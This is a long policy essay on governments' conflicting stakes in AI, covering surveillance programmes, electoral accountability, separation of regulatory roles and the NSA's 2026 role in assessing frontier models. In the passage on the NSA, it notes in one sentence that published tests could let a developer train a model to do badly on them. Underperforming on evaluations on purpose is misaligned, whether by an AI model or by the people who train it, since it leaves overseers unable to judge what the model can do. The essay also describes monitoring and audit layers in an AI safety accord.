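Voters get more from officials who value their office highly and less from officials who know a great deal that voters don't. Voters have less control when only two parties compete, because the losing party can expect to return to power soon. They lose all control if they look only at what they personally receive. The official then needs to satisfy only the majority that demands the least, and voters keep lowering their demands to be part of it until nobody gets anything. Voters can avoid this by judging officials on how the whole country has done.

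Ferejohn concluded that voters should keep the same standard forever. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found that this solution is flawed because voters do better with a standard that starts strict and becomes more lenient. Their correction changes which rule is best for voters but doesn't affect why a rule can work.

A simpler calculation applies the idea to conflicts of interest. Suppose an official gains b by serving a secondary interest, for example by expanding a surveillance programme that voters would reject. Let p be the chance that voters find out, q the chance that the official then loses office, and V the value of the office. The official holds back if

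p × q × V > b

With V = 100 and b = 10, the results are:

| Programme | p | q | Expected loss | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | Holds back |
| Secret | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Goes ahead |
| Public, but few voters care | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5 | Goes ahead |

If half of the officials who are caught lose office, the official holds back only when the chance of being caught is above 20 percent. Making office more attractive would do little to deter the secret programme, because V, the value of holding office, would have to rise above 400.

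The calculation leaves out officials who would refuse on principle. It also assumes that every official faces the voters. But the head of an intelligence agency fears dismissal by a president, and the US Constitution bars a second-term president from running again, so only the president's party can lose the next election.

### Whose support a leader needs

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists, explains why leaders with the same motives behave differently. The "selectorate" is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

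A leader with $1 billion to spend on staying in power can give $1 million each to a thousand generals and party officials, if their support is enough. If the leader needs ten million voters, the same money comes to $100 each, and spending it on clean water or honest courts probably wins more support. On this theory, democratic leaders serve more people because they can't afford to bribe them all. This is a possible answer to Brennan and Buchanan, because it explains how some governments could behave better even if ministers and executives have the same motives.

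The evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the statistical support disappeared once the analysis controlled properly for democracy itself. The scholars who developed the theory replied with new tests that they thought confirmed it. Even if the theory is right, leaders have little reason to serve people outside the winning coalition. Foreigners aren't in the selectorate, and a small minority may be in it for generations without any leader needing its votes.

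### The telephone records programme

For years, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The programme began on presidential orders after the September 2001 attacks. From 2006, a court that meets in secret approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators obtain records relevant to a terrorism inquiry.

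USA Today reported the outlines of the NSA's phone-records programme in May 2006, but the government didn't confirm it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or "not wittingly". Three months later the Guardian published a court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The order required a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records daily.

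Americans voted in two presidential elections between the first report and the leak and replaced a Republican president with a Democrat, but the programme continued under both presidents. Section 215 also had expiry dates, and Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, when most citizens did not know how the government was interpreting it.

After the leak, one federal judge found the programme probably unconstitutional in December 2013, and another upheld it eleven days later. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, had reached the same conclusion in January 2014 by three votes to two. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

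Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in June 2015, with a vote of 338 to 88 in the House. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to request particular ones. The agency stopped using even this narrower system in 2019.

Elected politicians therefore acted within two years of the leak, much as the calculation predicts when p jumps towards 1. But p had risen because a contractor broke the law, not because of an election. The intelligence committees' elected members had known about the programme all along, as defenders of the system can point out, but they couldn't tell voters what they had approved.

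### The renewal of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a public law, so voters at least know it exists. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. According to Michigan Public (2026), the agencies collect messages from hundreds of thousands of people a year, and the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results. The FBI can search the collection, which also includes messages that Americans exchange with these foreigners.

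People can know that the law exists without knowing whether the government is abusing it. Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024, but CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reported that two years later supporters and critics still couldn't agree on what the numbers showed. The surveillance court approved another year of collection in March 2026. In a letter read into the Senate record on 30 April, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the court's order within 15 days. The administration still hadn't published it by 22 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

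Section 702 had expired by then, on June 12. Republicans concerned about privacy had helped defeat a five-year extension and an 18-month one in April, WYSU (2026) reported, and Congress passed a 45-day extension instead. The House failed to pass another short extension in June.

In the April votes, the legislature was probably restraining the security services, but the June vote came amid what CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) described as an uproar over Bill Pulte, Trump's choice for acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that if Trump had chosen Jay Clayton a week earlier, "lots of pain might have been avoided", according to Newsday. An appointment is easier to see and argue about than the searches, which are secret.

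The surveillance also continued despite the lapse. The court's approval remains valid until March 2027, as the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, explains. During a similar gap in 2008, Yahoo refused to hand over data and the court ordered it to comply. Shortly before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to make up for the missing law.

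### Foreigners

Section 702 targets foreigners, but the debate in Congress has been almost entirely about Americans. In the Congressional Record, Senator Dick Durbin called the law an important tool for gathering foreign intelligence but objected to it as "a backdoor for warrantless surveillance of Americans". The best-known reform would require a warrant to search the collected messages for information about an American, but it wouldn't protect foreigners. Courts offer foreigners little more protection. The prevailing view, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, is that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches don't protect people whom the government targets abroad.

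Some foreigners have gained protection in other ways. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down agreements on sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. Many American companies depended on that data. In October 2022 President Biden set new limits on surveillance and created a body to hear complaints from people in approved countries. Europeans gained these protections through their court and the value of their market, but people in poorer countries usually have less legal and economic influence.

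Voters punish their governments for some of the harm that wars cause. David Karol and Edward Miguel estimated that American casualties in Iraq lost George W. Bush nearly 2 percent of the national vote in 2004. Autonomous weapons could reduce such casualties, but they would also weaken one of the main reasons voters have to object to a war.

### A minority that the majority can ignore

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to pick out claims for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many of the parents came from immigrant families. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros and lost their jobs or homes.

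Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal. Prime minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over it in January 2021. At the election two months later, his party came first again and gained a seat.

Voters knew about this case, so secrecy can't explain the result. The election took place during the pandemic, and voters appalled by the scandal might still have preferred Rutte to the alternatives. The families were also too few to change the result on their own. They did get an apology and a compensation scheme, but more because of the inquiry and the publicity than because of the vote.

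### Prevention and future people

People who aren't born yet can't vote, and living voters often give governments little credit for preventing harm. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared votes and federal spending in American counties across the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party did better where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on the vote.

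The government spent accordingly. From 1985 to 2004 it averaged $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single later election cycle and about $15 in all. These are averages, and the next project might save less because governments may already have paid for the most urgent ones.

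They also found signs that elections create a conflict of interest. Counties received about 1.8 percent more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there in the previous election. Preparedness money did not follow this pattern, presumably because it didn't win votes.

Voters may care more about prevention than politicians think. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study that supports this, and suggests that legislators could win votes by acting on it. But people can support preparedness in principle and still vote without noticing who paid for a levee.

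If a government prevents a disaster by testing AI models for dangerous abilities, nobody knows the disaster would have happened. A government that attracts a data centre, however, can show voters the building. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to favour the AI industry over precautions whose benefits come later, even if they own no shares in AI companies.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

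Elections can still change AI policy when people feel its effects. Before the November 2026 US midterms, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the news site Transformer judged that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. It thought the results made strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it.

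Transformer also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A voter has one vote to cover many issues, so a party can win with an unpopular position on any of them. The complaints that candidates took up concerned electricity bills, jobs and children, and were mostly about companies rather than governments' use of AI for spying or fighting.

Surveillance gets little attention by comparison, as the weeks after the election show. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, pressed for the old Congress to renew Section 702 before the new one took over in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, although the incoming majority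 would probably reform the law. The plan would settle the matter before the newly elected members could consider it, in a bill that few legislators want to defeat. Members of the old Congress do keep their powers until January, and the programme's supporters may sincerely fear a gap in intelligence. Both articles also come from publications hostile to the programme.

Public attention had also been low a year earlier. Marquis (2025) wrote in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, about half a year before the deadline, that "nobody is saying much" about renewal.

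### Rules on disclosing government AI

Disclosure rules are little use to voters if a new government can drop them, but some in the United States have lasted. In December 2020, the first Trump administration told federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and the requirement stayed in place through Biden's presidency and after Trump's return (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*). In 2022, Congress helped by requiring the lists by law for five years.

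Protections for people affected by the government's use of AI have been less durable. A 2024 memorandum from Biden's budget office required agencies to tell people when AI had influenced certain decisions about them, and to let them opt out in some cases. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply, and the Trump administration dropped both requirements in April 2025, so they were fully in force for about four months. People can still appeal these decisions, but they have little reason to if they don't know AI was involved.

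A list of systems helps a journalist or an opposition politician more than the person whose benefits stopped. Gaikwad and colleagues found the same problem in North Carolina, where state rules require agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but create no enforceable right. Agencies also don't always follow such rules. An earlier review cited by Gaikwad and colleagues could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. The federal lists also leave out intelligence agencies' systems, which voters know least about.

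### Surveillance in democracies and autocracies

Research on repression in general is more informative than Feldstein's count of countries with AI surveillance, which can't show whether elected governments use the technology less against opponents. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong compared 147 countries between 1976 and 1996 and found that democracy reduced abuses such as torture and political killings, but only above a fairly high level of democracy. Below that level, somewhat freer elections made no difference. Their study covered violence, not surveillance, and it ended long before police had modern AI.

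In American cities, voters can limit police surveillance through the officials they elect. In May 2019, San Francisco's elected supervisors banned the city's police from using facial recognition, and other cities followed. A Chinese city has no elected council that could overrule its police in this way. In March 2024, however, San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, which let the police try out new surveillance tools for up to a year before submitting rules for them to the supervisors.

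People who want less crime may have good reasons to vote for a surveillance programme. But if most voters like the programme, the official behind it gains from publicity, and anyone it harms has to rely on a court.

### Which stakes voters can correct

Elections work best as a check on stakes that are public and affect a large part of the electorate. Voters can see that a government owns shares in a chipmaker, charges for export licences or dictates what chatbots may say, and they can vote against it if they dislike the results. This check is far from perfect, since a government might use dividends or chatbots that flatter it to win votes.

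Elections help with secret intelligence programmes only after someone else has exposed the facts. They offer almost no protection to foreigners whom an army targets or an agency watches, because officials can harm them openly without losing votes. Small minorities need courts or allies, and future people need rules that give governments a reason to prevent disasters. Elections therefore answer the parity argument well when a government regulates companies' chatbots for its own citizens, but poorly when it decides how its security services may use AI, because its own stake is larger there.

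## Whether a government can separate its roles in AI

Separating roles means giving one body the job of promoting or using a technology and another the job of overseeing it, with neither answering to the other. It is a natural remedy where elections fail, because an inspector with a security clearance can judge a programme that voters don't know about. Governments have tried it with nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling, often after a disaster.

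### Nuclear power

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors, while still running the country's nuclear weapons plants. Critics thought it usually put promotion ahead of regulation. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the government's own specialists doubted the safety standards the commission was defending.

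Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Promotion and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited much of the old commission's staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator's work.

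The 1974 law also left most weapons plants under the supervision of the department that ran them. In June 1989 FBI agents raided one of these plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that operated it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Congress had created an outside safety board for weapons plants in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject. The government therefore separated its roles much more firmly for power companies' reactors than for the weapons plants, where its own stake was larger.

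Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, requires member countries to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body concerned with the "promotion or utilization" of nuclear energy. A similar rule for AI would separate the regulator from agencies that use AI as well as from ministries that subsidise it. But the treaty applies only to civilian nuclear power stations, and it relies on members reviewing each other's reports rather than on penalties.

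Japan had joined the treaty, yet its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. It found that the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power to the plant, but had not made TEPCO prepare for one.

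In 2012 Japan created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority and restricted its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, its first such refusal. But a 2023 law gave the industry ministry the power to decide how many years reactors may operate. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against that change.

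### Aviation and offshore drilling

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was created in 1958 to promote civil aviation as well as make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people, and that autumn Congress removed promotion from the agency's mandate. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to remove the public impression of a conflict, not to change how the agency was organised or what it did.

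The FAA's process for approving new aircraft created a more serious conflict, because manufacturers' employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf. In 2009 the FAA gave Boeing more control over selecting and managing these employees. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House committee found in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had not passed on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

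Congress responded by making the FAA approve each person who does this work and forbidding companies to pressure them. It let the delegation continue because the agency would have struggled to replace so many engineers. A regulator that depends on a company for expertise can favour it even if the regulator has no duty to promote the industry.

The US Minerals Management Service sold offshore drilling leases, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments, and also inspected the rigs. In 2008 an official investigation found that some staff in its royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sex with industry employees. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The interior secretary then divided the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

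All three new bodies still answered to the interior secretary. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the safety bureau investigated accidents and enforced the rules.

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan found that federal agencies that combined regulation with other work tended to perform worse than those that only regulated, but he argued that splitting an agency can also lose useful coordination. The effect of a split is hard to isolate because governments often change the rules, budget and leadership at the same time. The precedents support separation as a way to remove one source of pressure, but they give little reason to expect it to work without expert staff and political support. Political support can also disappear. In June 2025 President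 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a few weeks after ordering the commission to decide on new reactors faster.

### The US order of June 2026

With AI, the US government has recently moved towards combining roles. The NSA spies on foreign computer networks and helps to protect the government's most sensitive systems. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order dated 2 June, the White House also gave it a leading part in assessing commercial AI models. The process works as follows:

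1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" because it has crossed that threshold.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
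4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer can deny the government access to its model and still release it. But Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, pointed out that a developer can't refuse the label, which depends on a test it can't "see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) also warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that don't participate may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts.

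The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority over both the evaluation standards and the verdict, and that no outside expert checks either. It proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres depend for money on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and not on AI developers, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking.

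By August the government had finished the voluntary framework, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public would not learn the thresholds, the models covered or the names of the trusted partners. In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its standards for restricting models, with a classified annex if necessary.

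In a letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the progressive Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, similarly asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but not the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing rules only with the largest developers could strengthen those companies' hold on the market. Some of the groups campaign for stricter AI rules and others for lighter ones, so a shared policy aim is unlikely to explain the letter.

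A commentary in Semafor agreed that secrecy does not inspire confidence, since nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. But it said the government probably had not yet worked out much to hide. If so, publishing the framework would reveal that the assessment is weak, and Congress would need to know that too.

The government's promotional role affects the programme too. The White House told developers that the programme would leave out models with openly available weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The same day, national cyber director Sean Cairncross said he wanted "planet Earth" to prefer American open models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted the coincidence. Cairncross is also one of the officials the NSA must consult about which models to cover. There may be a technical reason for leaving out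 open models, but the public can't assess it without seeing the framework.

### The task force and the accord

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a White House AI task force. The task force's job includes keeping the United States ahead in AI and coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and public interest groups, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) reported that Clayton's responsibilities now extend to domestic technology and economic policy.

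Clayton once chaired the commission that regulates American stock markets, and *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported mostly positive reviews of his early work. But he also leads the agencies that use AI to spy. One of his deputies on the task force is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memorandum calling the company a security risk. Another is Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition. His agency has a different mission, but the whole task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

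The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days for its work. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. The advisers could provide an outside view, although the president appoints them as well.

The task force also follows up on an accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

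At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim for the board committees to first meet by then. The pledges remain voluntary. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

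Hamilton's warning about paymasters applies to these auditors, because the companies they check will hire them. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, the United States dealt with the same problem in financial auditing by creating a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord's four layers include nothing similar. They also cover only what the companies do, so nobody hired under the accord will examine how a spy agency uses the models.

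### The British and American testing institutes

Civilian bodies also test AI models for the British and American governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which carried out the test of DeepSeek, is part of the Commerce Department.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | NSA under the June order |
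|---|---|---|---|
| Parent ministry | Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce | Defense |
| Ministry's other stakes | Attracting AI investment | AI exports, chip licences and the Intel shares | Espionage and military uses |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None |
| Openness | Publishes research on models' abilities and safeguards | Has published some evaluations | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |

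Neither institute meets the standard in the nuclear treaty, because both belong to ministries that promote the technology. They can still do good work. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations of unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. But an institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to keep developers happy, because a critical report could make the next company less willing to cooperate.

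Levi and colleagues think the UK's institute has a larger established role in testing than the American framework provides. But the institute is also connected to the security services. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the institute. That may be a sensible way to share expertise, but it means that a body set up to test models also gives intelligence agencies access to them.

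In the United States, spy agencies and the civilian Commerce Department disagreed in May about who should evaluate AI models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). After the June order, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the administration about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) does not establish that the reports were true. If they were, the public lost a source of information about models just as the NSA's classified tests were beginning.

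### Knowledge and temptation at the NSA

There is a serious case for giving the job to the NSA. Its staff know how foreign governments break into networks, and some of that knowledge is classified. Civilian testers without that knowledge might focus on the wrong abilities or miss a dangerous one. Publishing the tests could also let a developer avoid the label by training a model to do badly on them.

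The NSA also has a defensive mission. The June order makes it part of a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software flaws. The Record reported that in early December 2026, after AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography, the agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to newer standards faster. An agency that cared only about spying might have preferred everyone to keep the weaker systems.

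But the NSA also benefits from unfixed flaws, because it can use them to enter foreign computers. It reportedly kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years. When hackers stole the tool that exploited it, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. Many organisations had not installed the fix by May, when the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw and disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts.

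Officials from several agencies now decide together which flaws to disclose, with the NSA as secretariat. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

A model that is good at finding software flaws makes this conflict sharper. If it found a hundred unknown flaws in common software during the NSA's 30 days of early access, the public would usually want companies to fix them at once, while the agency might want to keep the most useful few secret. The June order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the details are in the confidential framework, so outsiders don't know whether the NSA may use a model for its own hacking while assessing it.

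The NSA wants the models for more than testing. According to Defense One (2026), it uses AI in its own operations while taking a leading role in AI policy. Its deputy director told reporters in August that the agency wants access to every model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This interest could bias its judgment in either direction, since a low threshold would bring it more models, but a lenient assessment might keep developers willing to share them.

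A similar conflict has already damaged a technical standard. In 2006 the US standards institute, which now houses CAISI, approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. In 2007 cryptographers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and the institute dropped the method in 2014.

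A review group appointed by President Obama recommended in December 2013 that the government move the NSA's defensive branch to a separate agency. It also wanted different people to lead the NSA and Cyber Command, the military force that attacks and defends networks. Obama kept one person in charge of both, and in 2016 the NSA merged its spying and defensive branches. Officials thought people who break into networks and people who protect them learn from each other.

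The two commands still share a leader. In written answers published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), Joshua Rudd, the nominee for the job, promised to "maintain a strategic balance between the distinct roles", a promise that separating the roles is supposed to make unnecessary. He would also be responsible for protecting national security systems.

An agency can supply expertise without also making the decision. In 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission employed most of the government's reactor specialists, and Congress moved many of them to the new regulator. The NSA could likewise lend staff to a separate tester and brief it on classified threats without making the final judgment. This arrangement would be somewhat slower and less coordinated, which matters if a dangerous model is about to be released.

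### Independent oversight of intelligence

Outsiders can supervise secret work if they have access to it. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, many kinds of surveillance warrant need approval from a judicial commissioner as well as a minister. The commissioner must be a current or former senior judge, and normally has to approve the warrant before it takes effect. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads the judicial commissioners and a staff of inspectors, and has a panel of outside experts to advise on technology.

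The system has limits. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it had kept some people's data without the safeguards the law required. The commissioner called its handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful" and demanded improvements before approving more warrants. The commissioner had real power to intervene, but MI5 had known about the problems for years, and judges had approved its warrants while unaware of them. The commissioner's office also depends on the Home Office for funding, and it oversees the use of surveillance powers, not what AI models should value.

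The closest American counterpart, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, can examine secret counterterrorism programmes and publish its findings, but it can't stop a programme. Its report on the collection of phone records helped Congress end the practice. In 2024 the board held a public forum on the use of AI in counterterrorism.

In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one member, too few to issue a board report. Two of the three sued. A federal judge ruled in May that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The president could therefore halt much of the board's work without closing it or changing its legal duties. This supports Vermeule's doubt that independent agencies stay independent of presidents for long.

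### What separation would require

A credible overseer for AI could not belong to a ministry that promotes the industry or an agency that uses its products to spy. Dividing an agency isn't enough if every part still answers to the same minister, as the American offshore bureaus show. It would help if the overseer's members had fixed terms and were chosen partly by the legislature, and if the agencies it supervises didn't control its budget, as Madison's argument about appointments and pay suggests. In the United States, however, recent court decisions have made it easier for presidents to dismiss members of independent bodies.

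The overseer would also need a legal right to see models, test results and records of use, and its own technical staff with security clearances. Otherwise it would depend on the companies and agencies it supervised, as the FAA depended on Boeing. Japan's limits on staff moving back to a ministry that promotes the industry are worth copying, because an inspector who hopes to return to an agency has a reason not to offend it.

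The overseer would also need power over the government's own AI. The June order and the September accord both focus on companies' models and leave agencies to judge most of their own secret uses, much as the 1974 law left most weapons plants to the department that ran them. The overseer could approve high-risk surveillance systems before use, as British judges approve warrants, and order agencies to stop using a system that breaks the rules. A wartime general could reasonably object to waiting for approval of every software update, so the power would have to cover types of use rather than each version.

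Some of the overseer's work would still be secret, but the overseer could publish its standards and the number of systems it refused, and give legislators a classified annex. A change this large needs a law. A smaller change would let inspectors from outside the NSA read the existing framework and report publicly on whether the agency may do its own hacking with the models it assesses.

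## Whether companies or citizens' assemblies are less conflicted

An overseer with fixed terms and security clearances would still be part of the state. Anyone who thinks a government's stakes disqualify it has to say who should set AI values instead. The usual candidates are the companies that build AI models and citizens' assemblies, which are groups of people chosen by lot to study a question and recommend an answer.

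| | Governments | AI companies | Citizens' assemblies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they stand to gain | Military strength, surveillance powers, economic growth, staying in office | Revenue, share value, lighter regulation | Little for most members, sometimes more for the organisers |
| Whether they can coerce people | Yes, through police, courts and armies | Not directly, but they can cut off a service | No |
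| Whether people can leave or remove them | Voters can remove elected governments; leaving means emigrating | Users can often switch; only directors or owners can remove managers | Members go home when the work ends; nobody can vote them out |
| What they must disclose | Laws and budgets, with wide exceptions for security | Accounts, if listed; some facts about models, depending on the country | Usually nothing by law, though most publish their recommendations |
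| Who can overrule them | Courts and legislatures, where these are independent | Governments, courts and shareholders | Whoever commissioned them |

Citizens' assemblies look less conflicted than governments or companies, largely because they have so little power. They can't arrest anyone or sell anything, so they have less to protect, but governments and companies can also ignore them.

The entries for companies vary a great deal. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. OpenAI had a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity instead of investors, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after investors pressed for his return and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Many of the employees held equity they would soon be able to sell at a high price. The board's poor explanation of its decision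 may have mattered as much as the money, but the people with the smallest financial stake had the formal power to decide and couldn't make the decision last.

Switching isn't always possible either. A patient doesn't choose the model a hospital uses, and a suspect doesn't choose the one the police use.

### Companies' written rules on governments and power

Some developers publish the values they want their models to have, including how a model should treat people in power. Anthropic does this in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which states that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The next sentence reads, "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article that praises the document's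 seriousness, quotes that sentence.

Claude is supposed to judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately by whether the process is fair, whether they can be held to account, and whether they are acting openly. The reasoning is close to that of the coup researchers. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse, as some of those people would. But a lawful surveillance programme could meet the standard for fair process and fail the one for openness, and Claude's judgement would then depend on how Anthropic trained it to weigh the two.

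OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, gives more weight to following instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to follow only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That worry is fair, but a model that follows instructions favours the people who give them, some of whom work for governments.

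The Model Spec therefore includes red lines, one of which rules out using the models for persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective. This promise covers only products that OpenAI runs itself, not a chatbot that a ministry builds on an OpenAI model. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI accepts that AI can "concentrate state power" and wants "accountable democratic institutions" to set the limits, which is consistent with Altman's defence of his Pentagon deal.

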